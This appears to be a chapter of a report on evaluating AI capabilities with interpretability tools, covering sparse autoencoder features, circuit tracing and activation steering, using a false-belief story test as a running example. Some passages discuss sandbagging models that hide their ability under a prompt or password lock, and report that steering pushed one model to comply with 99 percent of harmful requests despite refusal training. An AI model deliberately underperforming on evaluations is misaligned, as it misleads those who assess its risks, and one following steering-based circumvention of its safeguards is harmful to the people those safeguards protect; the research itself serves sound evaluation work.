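Worst-case reasoning becomes a problem in larger models. In one variant of the proof, Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices that the model multiplies together, each with only a small error. In the real model these errors mostly don't build up. But the researchers had no short explanation of why they don't, so the proof had to assume that the errors combined in the most harmful way. The assumed error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. A model with dozens of layers has far more places where this can happen, so bounds plausibly get looser with size, but the researchers did not test larger models. They suggest replacing strict guarantees with estimates for typical cases.

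Even a tight bound would not show whether a low score reflects inability or deliberate wrong answers. The proof concerns the answers the model gives, so a model that deliberately answers wrongly can't have a high guaranteed accuracy. A low bound is not evidence of inability either, since the models above were almost perfect when their guaranteed accuracy was 34.9 percent. Someone worried about a dangerous ability would rather know the highest accuracy a model could reach. The method allows other scoring rules, so a proof could in principle put a minimum on the error rate, but only for the inputs and model it covers.

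For the Maxi stories, the evaluator would also need to define precisely every possible story and its right answer, which is very hard in ordinary language, though easy for four numbers.

### What an active feature says about an ability

Tracing a circuit takes a lot of work, so it is tempting to look up a relevant feature and see whether it is active. A sparse autoencoder turns an activation vector h into a list z of feature activations, most of them zero, and rebuilds h as Dz, where D is the learned dictionary. Training typically minimizes

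‖h − Dz‖² + λ Σ|zⱼ|,

where the first term penalizes errors in rebuilding h and the second penalizes using many features at once. The value of zⱼ shows how strongly feature j is present. Researchers find out what the feature stands for by reading the texts on which it is most active.

Suppose the evaluator finds a feature that is active whenever a character is wrong about where something is. It is active in nearly all her stories, which shows that the model detects the situation. But it is equally active whether the right answer is the blue cupboard or the green one, so it can't determine which one the model names. A very strong activation doesn't mean greater skill. For evidence of the skill itself, she needs to find a feature that changes with the right answer between otherwise similar stories and show that altering it changes the model's answer.

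An inactive feature is even harder to interpret. Barez and colleagues describe feature absorption, in which a specific feature takes over part of a general one. A feature for words that start with S may stay inactive on "short" because a separate feature for the word "short" is active instead. Similarly, a feature for characters who missed something might stay inactive when Maxi is asleep. Features can also merge. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that, without further assumptions, a sparse autoencoder can't reliably separate two features that always occur together in the training data. If characters in the data always leave the room just before something moves, one feature may represent both events.

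A more basic problem is that the list of features depends on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained sparse autoencoders on the same data in the same order, varying only the random starting weights. They paired the features of two autoencoders to make the pairs as similar as possible. They counted a feature as shared if its reading and writing directions were both matched to the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (identical directions have a similarity of 1).

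By this standard, two dictionaries of about 33,000 features for the small model Pythia-160M shared 42 percent of their features. Two dictionaries of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30 percent. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine dictionaries for the small model, about 35 percent of the features in each still appeared in no other. Many of these had a clear meaning. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest match in another dictionary was unrelated. So if the evaluator finds no feature for false beliefs in one dictionary, another might still contain one.

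Larger dictionaries agreed less, while an older type of sparse autoencoder, trained with the penalty shown above, agreed more. Agreement also depends on the amount of training data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million tokens. Only 2 percent of features closely matched one in the reference after training on 5 million tokens, and 29 percent did after 50 million. Yet the dictionary trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the activations nearly as well as the reference, and its best single feature for a given concept detected that concept about as accurately. A sparse autoencoder can therefore pass the usual quality checks even if most of its features would not appear in another training run.

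This instability may be less damaging than it sounds. Ghosh and colleagues cite work by Gerasimov and others which found that the unstable features carry little information and cluster in regions of activation space that do recur between runs. On this account, different dictionaries divide the same region in different ways. That would be a reason to rely on groups of features, or on features that recur in several dictionaries, rather than on a single feature from one dictionary.

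Lee and colleagues give other reasons for caution about single features: altering one often affects several behaviors, the effect can vary between similar inputs, and several features may influence the same behavior with no principled way to choose between them. Barez and colleagues suggest that a probe or another method trained with labels may be more reliable when an evaluator already knows which concept she is looking for. Features are more useful for finding something she didn't think to look for, such as a sign that the model treats her stories as riddles.

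### Circuits in larger language models

Induction heads are the best-known circuit in language models. When a text contains the sequence A B C A B, these attention heads attend to what followed the earlier A B and raise the score for C. Barez and colleagues describe how Olsson and others observed these heads forming between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. The models' ability to use earlier text improved sharply over the same period. Olsson and others measured this ability by comparing how well a model predicted the 500th token of a text and the 50th.

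The circuit and the ability could appear at the same time without being connected, so Olsson and others changed the architecture to make the circuit easier to form. One-layer models then gained an ability to use earlier text that they otherwise never develop, and deeper models gained it sooner. This is stronger evidence than the order of events in the addition network, because the ability changed when the researchers changed how easily the circuit formed. But continuing a repeated pattern is a simple skill, and in larger models even this computation is spread over more parts than the original description suggests.

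In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues introduced a method for tracing circuits in large models through features instead of attention heads. According to Barez and colleagues, it replaces a model's feed-forward layers with a cross-layer transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but is trained to approximate what those layers compute. The method then draws a graph for a single prompt, showing which features influenced which others in producing the answer. For Maxi's story, the graph might connect a feature for his absence to the old location of the chocolate, and then to the word "blue".

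The graph describes the substitute, which is not always a close copy of the model. When researchers ran an 18-layer model entirely on the substitute layers, its top prediction matched the original's on only about half of the prompts. Adding corrections can make the two match exactly on a given prompt, but these corrections represent whatever the features failed to explain. The method also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain why the model attended to one word rather than another. Barez and colleagues report that the substitutes are less accurate on complex reasoning and arithmetic than on recalling facts and grammar. The substitutes also require a lot of computing. A set for Gemma-2-9B took about 3,800 hours on a high-end graphics chip.

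A graph for one prompt explains one answer, but a capability score needs a mechanism that recurs across many. A 2026 method by Wu and Barez has the same limitation, because it finds small circuits for individual questions in ordinary language. The evaluator could trace all 100 stories and count how often the same features connect Maxi's absence to the answer. If that connection was complete in stories the model got right and broke at the same point in stories it got wrong, she would know which step to test next.

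Researchers have described circuits for whole tasks, but mostly narrow ones, such as continuing a repeated pattern, comparing two numbers, or picking the right person's name to complete a sentence. There appears to be no comparable circuit for the abilities that dangerous-capability tests focus on, such as finding and exploiting software flaws or planning a laboratory experiment. These tasks take many steps, and a model can do them in many ways, so a single circuit may not exist. An evaluator may still be able to find a circuit for one step of such a task, such as keeping track of a variable's value in a program. If that circuit works, she has ruled out one reason for a low score, but she has not tested the rest of the task.

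## Steering activations to draw out a capability

Activation steering lets an evaluator try to draw out an ability without knowing the circuit behind it. She needs only two sets of inputs that differ in the respect she cares about. She measures how the model's activations differ between the two sets and adds that difference to the activations while the model takes the test. If steering raised the score on the Maxi stories from 52 to 90, the model would have the ability under the most permissive conditions she wrote down, which allow altered activations.

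### Building a steering vector

The evaluator needs a vector that makes the model answer from Maxi's point of view, whatever the color. She could take a set of stories, end each in two ways, with "Where does Maxi think the chocolate is?" and with "Where is the chocolate?", and contrast the two versions. If Maxi left the chocolate in the blue cupboard in half of the stories and in the green one in the rest, the colors should roughly cancel out in the averages. Contrasting stories where the right answer is blue with stories where it is green would instead give a vector that pushes every answer toward blue, which is right only half the time.

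She also has to decide which token's activations to collect. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) compared several choices in three models, which they steered to mention a topic, adopt a style, refuse requests or write nonsense. Vectors from the last token of a prompt that asked for the behavior succeeded 48 percent of the time on average, compared with 20 percent for vectors averaged over answers that already showed the behavior. Ye and colleagues conclude that the best activations come from just before the model produces the behavior. For the Maxi stories, that is the last token before the answer.

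With N stories, the steering vector is the average difference between the two versions:

v = (1/N) Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻),

where hᵢ⁺ is the activation vector for story i with the question about Maxi's belief, and hᵢ⁻ is the one with the question about the real location. This equals the difference between the two means. During the test, she replaces the activations h at the same layer with

h′ = h + αv,

where α sets the strength.

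In a toy model, each activation vector contains only two numbers. For two stories, the belief question produces (4, 1) and (6, 3), which average (5, 2). The question about the real location produces (1, 2) and (3, 4), which average (2, 3). The steering vector is the difference, (3, −1). The later layers name the cupboard where Maxi believes the chocolate is if the first number is larger, and the cupboard where it really is if the second is larger. On a new story, the belief question produces (1, 3), so the model wrongly names the real location. Adding 0.5 times the steering vector (α = 0.5) gives (2.5, 2.5), a tie. With α = 1, the result is (4, 2), and the model answers correctly.

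Later layers in a real model are not this simple, and a vector that is too strong ruins the output, so the evaluator has to search for a layer and a strength that work. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) first tried every layer of four models at strengths of −1 and +1, then tested nine strengths between −2 and 2 on the nine layers around the best one. The best layers were around a third to a half of the way through the Llama and Mistral models but about two thirds through Qwen2.5.

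As with probes, the best of many settings can look good by luck. If she tried nine strengths on each of 30 layers, and all 270 settings only reshuffled the model's guesses, the best one would still get about 35 of 50 stories right. She should therefore choose the setting on some plots and report the score on others. When Raj did this for behaviors such as flattery and refusal, steering raised the probability of the targeted answer by about 12 percentage points on both the old and the new questions. She should also test random vectors of the same size, which had almost no effect in Raj's experiment.

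### The elicitation overhang

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, hypothesize an "elicitation overhang", meaning that models have abilities and information that nobody knows how to draw out. They point out that language models do much better on many benchmarks if the prompt tells them to think step by step or shows them answers to other questions. Such prompts don't add information about the question being asked, so the models must already have been capable of the higher scores.

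They also suggest that some abilities may be out of reach of any prompt. Suppose a model has learned to imitate eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians. It may contain what it needs to write eloquent mathematics. But nothing in its training text was both eloquent and mathematical, so a model that imitates the text accurately will give such writing a low probability, and perhaps no prompt will elicit it. Changing the activations might turn on both skills at once.

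The step-by-step example shows that people can be slow to find a prompt that works, but they did find one. The poets and mathematicians are a thought experiment. Turner and colleagues' experiments changed the topic and tone of what models wrote. They built vectors from as little as one pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". A vector for weddings made GPT-2-XL, an early language model, mention weddings in over 90 percent of its texts, compared with about 2 percent without it. But writing about weddings isn't a skill the model had seemed to lack. To test the hypothesis, researchers need a case where ordinary prompts fail and a change to the activations works.

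### A model that could draw small blue circles

Park and colleagues studied such a case by requesting small blue circles from diffusion models. These models turn random noise into a picture guided by a request, which here was a list of numbers giving a circle's color and size. The researchers trained each model on 2,048 pictures of each of the other three combinations of color and size, and used a separate classifier to judge the results. They repeated the experiment five times with different random seeds.

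A small network inside the model first converts the request into a vector h. Park and colleagues altered this vector:

h′ = h + α h_blue − β h_large.

Here h_blue is the component of h along the direction for strong blue, and h_large is the component along the direction for large size. The change makes the request bluer and less large. They tried four values each for α and β.

From about 6,000 training steps, altering the vector produced small blue circles in all five runs. Ordinary requests worked from about 8,000 steps in some runs and failed in others. Before 6,000 steps, neither approach worked, and the models drew something closer to the large blue or small red circles they were trained on. The researchers had more chances to succeed with 16 altered vectors than with one ordinary request, but that alone wouldn't explain why altering the vector began to work at about the same time in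 every run. Park and colleagues conclude that the ability appeared suddenly, unlike the adding mechanism in Nanda and colleagues' network, which formed gradually.

However, exaggerated requests worked just as early as the altered vectors. In one setup, the blue in the training pictures was a dull shade with red, green and blue values of (0.4, 0.4, 0.6), and the researchers requested shades up to (0.05, 0.05, 0.95). So an evaluator who thought to request an unnaturally strong blue would have found the ability without access to the model's internals. In a second experiment, the word "red" was missing from half of the training requests for red triangles. Exaggerated requests for a blue triangle worked perfectly after about 1,000 steps, while ordinary ones still failed in three of five runs after 2,000.

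In another test, Park and colleagues took the small network that processes requests in a fully trained model and put it into earlier versions of the same model. In some runs, this let the earlier versions draw small blue circles from ordinary requests, from about the point in training when the altered vectors started to work. These versions could apparently already draw the circles but had not finished learning to interpret the request. In other runs the swap did not help, so this may not be the whole explanation.

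The strongest evidence for abilities that prompts don't reach comes from an image model trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The training pictures showed men with and without hats but only women without hats. Ordinary requests for a woman with a hat never worked, even after two million training steps. When the researchers altered the model's internal vectors, it produced women with hats, and its success rate rose at around 500,000 steps. The researchers could only choose between fixed categories when making requests, so they had less room to try unusual prompts than they would with a language model.

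### Playing better chess

Chess gives a clearer measure of skill. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two small language models on 16 million games between human players. The models received only the written moves and learned to predict the next character. Estimating the players' skill helps with this task because the games include both weak and strong players. A probe on the larger model's activations distinguished players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5 percent accuracy, compared with 69.3 percent for the same probe on an untrained network.

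Karvonen averaged the activations from 2,000 games between strong players and 2,000 between weak ones, and subtracted the second average from the first. He added this skill vector while the models played against the chess program Stockfish at its lowest level, which has a rating of roughly 1300. He also subtracted it to see whether they would play worse. Half of the matches began from the normal starting position and half after 20 random moves. The table shows the win rate in percent over 5,000 games, with a draw counting as half a win:

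| Model and start of the game | No steering | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6 | 54.8 | 5.5 |
| 16 layers, random moves | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |
| 8 layers, random moves | 15.7 | 31.3 | 3.6 |

In games that opened with random moves, adding the skill vector made the larger model win 2.6 times as often. This is probably because such games look like games between bad players, so the model continues them with bad moves. Karvonen's probe classified 99.4 percent of these games as low-skill. An evaluator who tested the model only on these positions would have greatly underestimated its ability, and couldn't have instructed it to play better because it only takes chess moves as input.

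From a normal start, the gains were small, and part of them may be luck because Karvonen reports the best settings he found. He suggests that the model had little room to improve, since the average player in its training data was already better than the model. Subtracting the vector had a much larger effect, but making a model play worse is easier than making it play better, so a large drop is not evidence that a large gain is possible.

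Karvonen also tried a skill vector made from the probe's weights. On random positions, it raised the smaller model's win rate to only 24.7 percent, compared with 31.3 percent for the difference-of-means vector. The direction that best predicts skill is therefore not necessarily the best for steering.

### Making base models reason

A base model is a language model that has learned to predict text but has had no further training. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before answering. Developers turn base models into reasoning models mainly through reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for right answers, or distillation, which trains it to imitate reasoning written by another model. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) asked how much of a reasoning model's advantage they could recover by steering its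 base model.

Venhoff and colleagues first used a sparse autoencoder with a very small dictionary to sort the sentences that each reasoning model wrote into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. When they retrained one of these autoencoders with different random seeds, 93 percent of its features matched on average, so the instability that Paulo and Belrose found in large dictionaries was not a problem here.

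They then trained one steering vector per category rather than taking a difference of means. They ran the reasoning model's text through the base model and found the points where the two models predicted different next tokens. They trained the vectors to make the base model predict the reasoning model's token at these points, and trained a small network to choose the steering strength.

The steered base model wrote its own solutions while the reasoning model ran alongside it. Where both models predicted the same next token, nothing changed. Where they disagreed, the reasoning model's activations determined which category's vector to add. The researchers measured how much of the gap this closed:

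gap closed = (steered − base) / (reasoning − base).

They tested nine pairs of models on three sets of mathematics problems. The four pairs that used reinforcement learning closed 76 percent of the gap on average. The other five, four with distillation and one with a mixture of both methods, closed about 11 percent. Three of the pairs started from the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, which makes them easy to compare. These are their accuracies on MATH500, a set of competition problems:

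| Training of the reasoning model | Base | Steered base | Reasoning model | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 59.8% |
| Distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 14.8% |
| Mixture of both | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14.3% |

On GSM8K, a set of easier word problems, the same three pairs closed 94, 32 and 29 percent of the gap.

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use kinds of reasoning it already has, while distillation teaches it new ones. Control experiments on two of the reinforcement-learning pairs suggest that the vectors matter. Adding the vector for a random category closed only 20 to 28 percent of the gap, and replacing the vectors with random ones made the models perform worse than they did without steering. But the researchers acknowledge that the poor results with distillation could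 also mean they failed to find the right vectors.

They also argue that steering could not have given the base model the answers, because it affected only about 5 to 12 percent of tokens in the reinforcement-learning pairs. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the two models disagree on those tokens, which may therefore determine whether a solution succeeds. The vectors were also trained on text from the reasoning model, so it is harder to tell whether steering revealed an ability the base model already had or supplied part of it.

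The method also requires a second model that already reasons well. An evaluator can therefore use it to learn what a base model was close to doing, but not what hidden capabilities the strongest available model might have.

### Uneven gains and side effects

A single vector may help with some questions and hurt with others. In *Query-Adaptive Neuron Steering for LLMs*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons in a small Qwen model that were especially active on each subject in MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult exam questions, and amplified them by fixed amounts. Overall accuracy rose only from 31.6 to 32.9 percent. It rose 5.3 points in chemistry and fell 5.0 in philosophy, although the fall appears to amount to only five questions.

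They then trained a small network to decide, for each question, which neurons to amplify and by how much, rewarding it when the model answered correctly. Accuracy on new MMLU-Pro questions rose by 1.1 to 6.9 points in all seven models they tested. The gains mostly shrank on benchmarks the network had not trained on. Six of the seven models improved by 2.5 to 5.1 points on the GPQA-Diamond science questions, but four got slightly worse on LiveBench, another general test, and the smallest model lost 2.3 points on GSM8K. Much of what the network learned may therefore be specific to MMLU-Pro. This method also requires many questions with known answers, so it is closer to fine-tuning than adding a fixed vector is.

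Steering can also damage untested abilities. Raj chose settings that should lower a model's score by no more than three percentage points on any of three general benchmarks. On new questions, 40 of 55 such settings stayed within the limit and still changed the targeted behavior. But the same settings lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a benchmark outside those three, by 10.2 points on average. This average is a rough estimate, because the GSM8K test used only 64 problems and the loss was statistically clear in just 14 of 56 cases.

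For the Maxi stories, such side effects would make the model look less capable than it is. A vector might get the model to answer from Maxi's point of view but also make it confuse the cupboards. Asking simple questions about the story would reveal this, as it would after an ablation.

### Long and open-ended answers

Most steering experiments score a choice between two answers. To see whether the effects carry over to free writing, Raj gave the steered models 24 open questions for each of three behaviors, and another language model rated the answers from 0 to 4:

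| Behavior | Steered away | No steering | Steered toward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery (sycophancy) | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Made-up claims (hallucination) | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only flattery responded to steering as intended in both directions. Steering toward refusal slightly reduced refusals, and steering in either direction increased made-up claims. Some steered models also failed to stop writing. In 12 of 288 comparisons, at least one answer was still unfinished after 4,096 tokens, and Raj had to leave these comparisons out. No human checked the ratings.

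Venhoff and colleagues had more success with solutions of up to 2,048 tokens, but they steered only at selected points. Steering selectively may matter in long tasks, because a vector added at every token has many chances to disrupt something. *Mind Your Own Role* (2026), on steering language models that work together in assigned roles, warns that adding a vector indiscriminately can interfere with behavior that needs no correction. It describes a method that checks the activations to decide whether steering is needed.

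These experiments are very different from the tasks that matter most in dangerous-capability tests. To break into a computer network, for example, a model may have to take hundreds of actions and recover from its mistakes. A vector that raises scores on single answers by a few points could help at every step, or it could cause an early error that makes the rest of the attempt fail. The evaluator would have to test the steered model on the whole task to find out.

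### Prompting, steering or fine-tuning

The three ways of drawing out an ability make different demands on an evaluator:

| | Prompting | Steering with a fixed vector | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Time to write and test prompts | A few runs to build the vector, then a search for layer and strength | A training run, often several |
| Access | Ordinary use of the model | Reading and changing activations | Changing the weights, or a training service from the developer |
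| Reliability across inputs | Varies with the wording | Varies with the subject, layer and strength | Depends on how closely new questions resemble the training examples |
| Examples needed | None, or a few solved ones | One contrasting pair to thousands, plus scored questions to choose the setting | Solved examples of the task |

Steering takes almost no extra computation once the vector exists. Karvonen points out that adding a vector to the activations is equivalent to adding it to one of the network's bias terms, which are constants that a layer adds to its output. With the vector added there, the model runs at its normal speed, and anyone with the weights could make the change permanent.

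The evaluator can also build the vector without knowing any right answers. Karvonen used ratings to contrast strong with weak chess players, and did not need to know the best move in any position. This could help with tasks the evaluator cannot solve herself. But she still needs some questions she can score, because she has to choose a layer and a strength.

These studies give little evidence about which method draws out the most ability. When Turner and colleagues tried to make a model called OPT less toxic, steering lowered its toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112, while prompting raised it to 0.200. But toxicity isn't a skill, and they left out fine-tuning because they wanted to compare lighter methods. Raj compared steering with random and scrambled vectors but not with prompts. The large gains from better prompting in Villuri and colleagues' logic task suggest that good prompts can be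 hard to beat.

The evaluator should therefore try several prompts first, including ones with worked examples and room to reason, and add the steering vector to the best of them. If she steers only the original prompt, she may credit steering with a gain that a better prompt would also have produced. If steering adds nothing, that is only weak evidence that the model lacks the ability. Her two questions may not have produced the right contrast, or the ability may need different changes at different points in the text, as it did in Venhoff and colleagues' experiments. She can then try fine-tuning, if her claim allows it.

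## Telling whether steering revealed the capability or supplied it

Suppose steering raises the model's score on new Maxi stories from 52 to 90. That increase would not be enough to show that the model could predict Maxi's behavior before steering. Maxi misses the move in all of her stories, so the right answer is always the cupboard where the chocolate started. A steering vector that makes the model name the starting cupboard would supply a rule that fits the test, and the score would be high even if the model represented nothing about Maxi's beliefs. The steered model may also be working from activations that no story would produce, in which case the score describes a modified system rather than the original model.

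### How a vector can contain the answers

Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *Activation Flow*, build a steering vector from questions with known answers. For each four-choice question, they take the model's scores for the four answers and set target scores that put the right answer 5 above the best wrong one. They then solve for a single vector that, when added at one layer, moves all the scores to their targets. With 40 questions there are 160 scores to match, and in Qwen2.5-7B the vector has 3,584 numbers to adjust. With so many more unknowns than conditions, an exact solution usually exists even if the labels are false, so a perfect score on those 40 questions would not show whether the model knew the answers.

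Testing on new questions helps show whether steering revealed the capability or supplied it, because the answers to the 40 science questions used to train the steering don't contain the answers to others. Tan and colleagues hid the ability of six models, three with a prompt telling the model to underperform and three with a password lock. Steering raised average accuracy on new questions from 5 to 85 percent, compared with 92 percent for the same models when their ability wasn't hidden. Fine-tuning on the same number of examples reached 88 percent but trained about 3,000 times as many parameters.

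A version that used only the five directions with the strongest effect on the scores missed the targets. It still did better on new questions than the version that hit them exactly in 16 of 18 comparisons. Tan and colleagues suspect that the other directions mostly fit peculiarities of the labeled questions.

### States that no prompt produces

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that steering almost surely puts a model in an internal state that no prompt could produce. A function is surjective if every possible output has some input that produces it. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (2025) studies this property for network components such as attention layers, which take vectors of real numbers as input. Prompts, however, are made of tokens from a fixed vocabulary and have a maximum length, so there are finitely many of them and they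 produce only finitely many points in activation space. A randomly chosen steering vector has zero probability of moving an activation exactly onto one of those points.

Real steering vectors aren't random, since researchers compute them from the model's own activations. For these, Mishra and colleagues define

g(Θ) = ‖natural activation for prompt s′ − steered activation for prompt s‖²,

where Θ stands for the model's weights. A match between the two activations means that g is zero. If the network uses smooth activation functions, g is analytic in the weights, meaning that it equals its Taylor series near every point. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, much as a parabola touches zero at isolated points. So it is enough to find one choice of weights for which g isn't zero, and Mishra and colleagues construct one. Weights drawn at random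 at the start of training then have zero probability of giving a match, and earlier work they rely on indicates that ordinary training doesn't change this. They also show that if someone designs a vector to produce a match at one token, the activations almost surely diverge at the next.

Experiments tested this on three models with at most about a billion parameters. A search algorithm recovered the original prompts from natural activations but failed at the first token when given steered activations. Choosing the nearest match at every token mostly returned the original prompt, which produced the unsteered response.

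The theorem also applies to a steering vector too short to change a single answer, so the lack of an exact match between a steered state and any natural state is not evidence that the model has left its normal range. Mishra and colleagues leave near matches to later work. Their proof also ignores how real computers round numbers, although their experiments gave similar results in a heavily rounded model.

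Different internal states can also lead to the same answer. Llama-3-8B-Instruct complied with 3.8 percent of a set of harmful requests. Steering raised this to 99.0 percent, and forcing the response to begin with the word "Here" raised it to 92.8 percent. A version of the model trained to resist internal changes complied with none of the requests, with or without the forced opening, but with 91.0 percent under steering.

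If people can only prompt a deployed model, a steered score of 90 is a reason to keep looking for a better prompt, but it doesn't show that one exists. If the weights are public, users can build the steered model themselves. The evaluator should still report what was used to build the steering vector. Almost anyone could build one from 40 labeled questions, but only people with access to a stronger model could build one from its solutions.

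### Steering as another form of prompting

An opposing view treats prompts and vectors as two ways of changing the same thing. In Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, that thing is the model's degree of belief that a certain concept applies, such as that it should answer as a narcissist would. Examples in the prompt add evidence for the concept, and a steering vector changes how likely the model takes it to be beforehand. On a logarithmic scale the two effects add up:

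log odds = a·m + b + γN^c.

Here m is the steering strength, N is the number of examples in the prompt, b is the starting belief, and a, γ and c are constants the researchers fit to the model's behavior. Suppose b is −4, γ is 1 and c is 0.5. Without steering, 16 examples bring the log odds to zero, where the model gives the narcissist's answer half the time. With a vector that adds 2 to the log odds, four examples are enough to reach that point.

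The formula closely predicted average behavior in Llama-3.1-8B. Across five personas, its predictions for steering strengths not used to fit it had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. The predictions became inaccurate when the vectors were too strong.

Mishra and colleagues reply that prompts and vectors still work differently inside the model. When they put 32 to 64 examples of harmful answers in a prompt, Llama began to comply, but its activations were further from the steered ones than they were with no examples. Both results can be true, because Bigelow and colleagues predict outputs and Mishra and colleagues compare internal states. The prediction about outputs is more useful to an evaluator who cares about what users can obtain. She could use the fitted formula to estimate how many solved stories in the prompt should match her vector, then test a prompt with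 that many.

Bigelow and colleagues, however, chose behaviors they expected models to show nearly 100 percent of the time given at most 128 examples. Their results can't show whether prompts and vectors remain interchangeable for an ability that no known prompt brings out, which is the case that matters here.

Zhu and Zhu (2026) found a more local connection in *One Token Can Be Enough*. They prove that, under certain conditions, a steering vector exists that changes an attention head's output in the same way as adding a token to the prompt. An attention head outputs a weighted average of values from earlier tokens. Suppose the last token of a prompt has weight 1 and value 2, and an extra token would have weight 3 and value 6. Together they would have a total weight of 4 and an average value of (1 × 2 + 3 × 6)/4 = 5. If steering gives the last token a weight of 4 and a value of 5, the head's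 output is the same as if the extra token had been added.

The proof covers one layer and holds the activations of the other tokens fixed. Zhu and Zhu say they haven't established equivalence for a whole model, so their result doesn't conflict with the theorem about unreachable states. In OLMo 3 7B, the match generally became less accurate as they added prompt tokens or steered more positions. A one-word instruction may therefore be easier to imitate by steering than a page of worked examples.

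### Testing what the model does with the change

An evaluator can test whether the model reasons from what she changed, even if no prompt could produce the steered state. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, fine-tuned language models to follow a series of moves and write down the current state after each one. They altered the internal representation of a written state without changing the text. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the altered state 80 and 91 percent of the time, compared with about 2 percent after equally complex edits in random directions. When they substituted a different next move, the result changed accordingly, which would not have happened if the edit had merely pushed the model toward a fixed answer.

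A similar test would work for Maxi. The evaluator changes the encoded belief from blue to green and adds a sentence in which Maxi hears that someone has swapped the contents of the two cupboards. A model that reasons from the altered belief should answer blue. If it still answers green, the edit probably acts on the answer rather than on the belief.

Ordinary steering vectors can be far outside a model's normal range. Shih and colleagues gave models prompts with scrambled examples, then steered a Qwen model to put verbs into the past tense and a Llama model to translate from English into Spanish. The vectors that worked were 77 and 26 times as long, respectively, as the typical difference between the activations for a scrambled and a correct prompt. They had 54 and 82 percent of the effect of copying in the correct prompt's activations at the layer where steering worked and every later one.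 Vectors of natural length had almost no effect. Copying the correct activation at that layer alone also had almost no effect, which suggests that the model normally spreads this information over several layers.

The Spanish must still have come from the model's own weights rather than the vectors, because the words in the test were new and one fixed vector can hardly contain their translations. An unnatural intervention can therefore reveal a real ability, even though we learn little from it about how the model would normally use that ability. Tan and colleagues' results also support this. Their vectors were nearly at right angles to those built from the same models' honest answers, yet both kinds often recovered the ability.

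### Controls and what their results mean

The evaluator can narrow down the explanations for her score of 90 by running several comparisons. These scores are invented, and guessing would get about 50:

| What she tests | Steered score | What this suggests | What about 90, or 50 in the last two rows, would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors of equal length | 51 | The direction matters | Almost any disturbance removes the obstacle |
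| A vector for another task, of equal length | 56 | The effect is mostly specific to beliefs | The vector may help the model follow questions in general |
| A genuinely weaker model, with its own vector | 54 | The method doesn't give this ability to any model | The method may supply the ability |
| A model never trained on stories about mistaken people, with its own vector | 53 | The ability comes from training | The method may teach a rule that solves the test |
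| Stories in which Maxi watches the move | 88 | The model takes account of what Maxi saw | Below 50: the vector makes it name the starting cupboard |
| New types of problem, such as a mislabeled box | 83 | The ability extends beyond the original plots | The vector fits one kind of story |

Success with random vectors would support the claim that the model has the ability, because a random vector contains no information about beliefs. It would refute only the researcher's explanation of why her own vector worked. Some researchers add random noise to a model's weights for the same reason, hoping to disrupt deliberate underperformance.

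Results with vectors from other tasks are harder to interpret. Shih and colleagues found that their Llama model responded selectively to the vector for the right task, while their Qwen model responded to several structured vectors of the same length. For a model like Qwen, a high score in the second row would be weak evidence against the ability but strong evidence against a special "belief" direction.

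Raj used two stricter controls. First, Raj rebuilt the vector from the same contrasting pairs of examples but randomly flipped the order of subtraction within pairs, which destroys the contrast. Second, Raj scaled random vectors until they disrupted the model's predictions on unrelated prompts about as much as the real vector did. Both controls had almost no effect on the targeted behavior, so neither the examples alone nor the general disturbance could explain the average gain of 12 points.

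The two comparison models help answer different questions. The weaker model may have been trained on plenty of stories about mistaken people but fail to combine the details, while the other was trained without examples of false beliefs. The second kind is hard to find because false beliefs appear in most fiction, so an evaluator might have to train a small one on filtered text. That model could also fail because it lacks related skills, such as keeping track of who is in the room. The evaluator should check that both models can report where the chocolate is. She also has to build a separate vector for each, since directions don't carry over between models with different activation spaces.

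### Counting the information in the vector

A steering vector can contain only as much information about the right answers as the evaluator put into it. Each Maxi label provides at most one bit because there are two cupboards, so a vector built from 50 solved stories contains at most 50 bits from their labels. Choosing the best of 270 combinations of layer and strength adds at most log₂ 270, or about 8 bits. If she builds the vector by contrasting two questions, she needs no labels, but the wording of the questions still specifies the task for the model.

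One of Tan and colleagues' results is especially persuasive evidence that steering revealed a capability the model already had. They raised the accuracy of a Qwen model under a sandbagging prompt from 4 to 59 percent using a single labeled question. The question had four options, so its label carried only two bits of information, which can't teach a model science. The argument is weaker for the Maxi stories, because "name the starting cupboard" is a short rule that a few labels could pick out.

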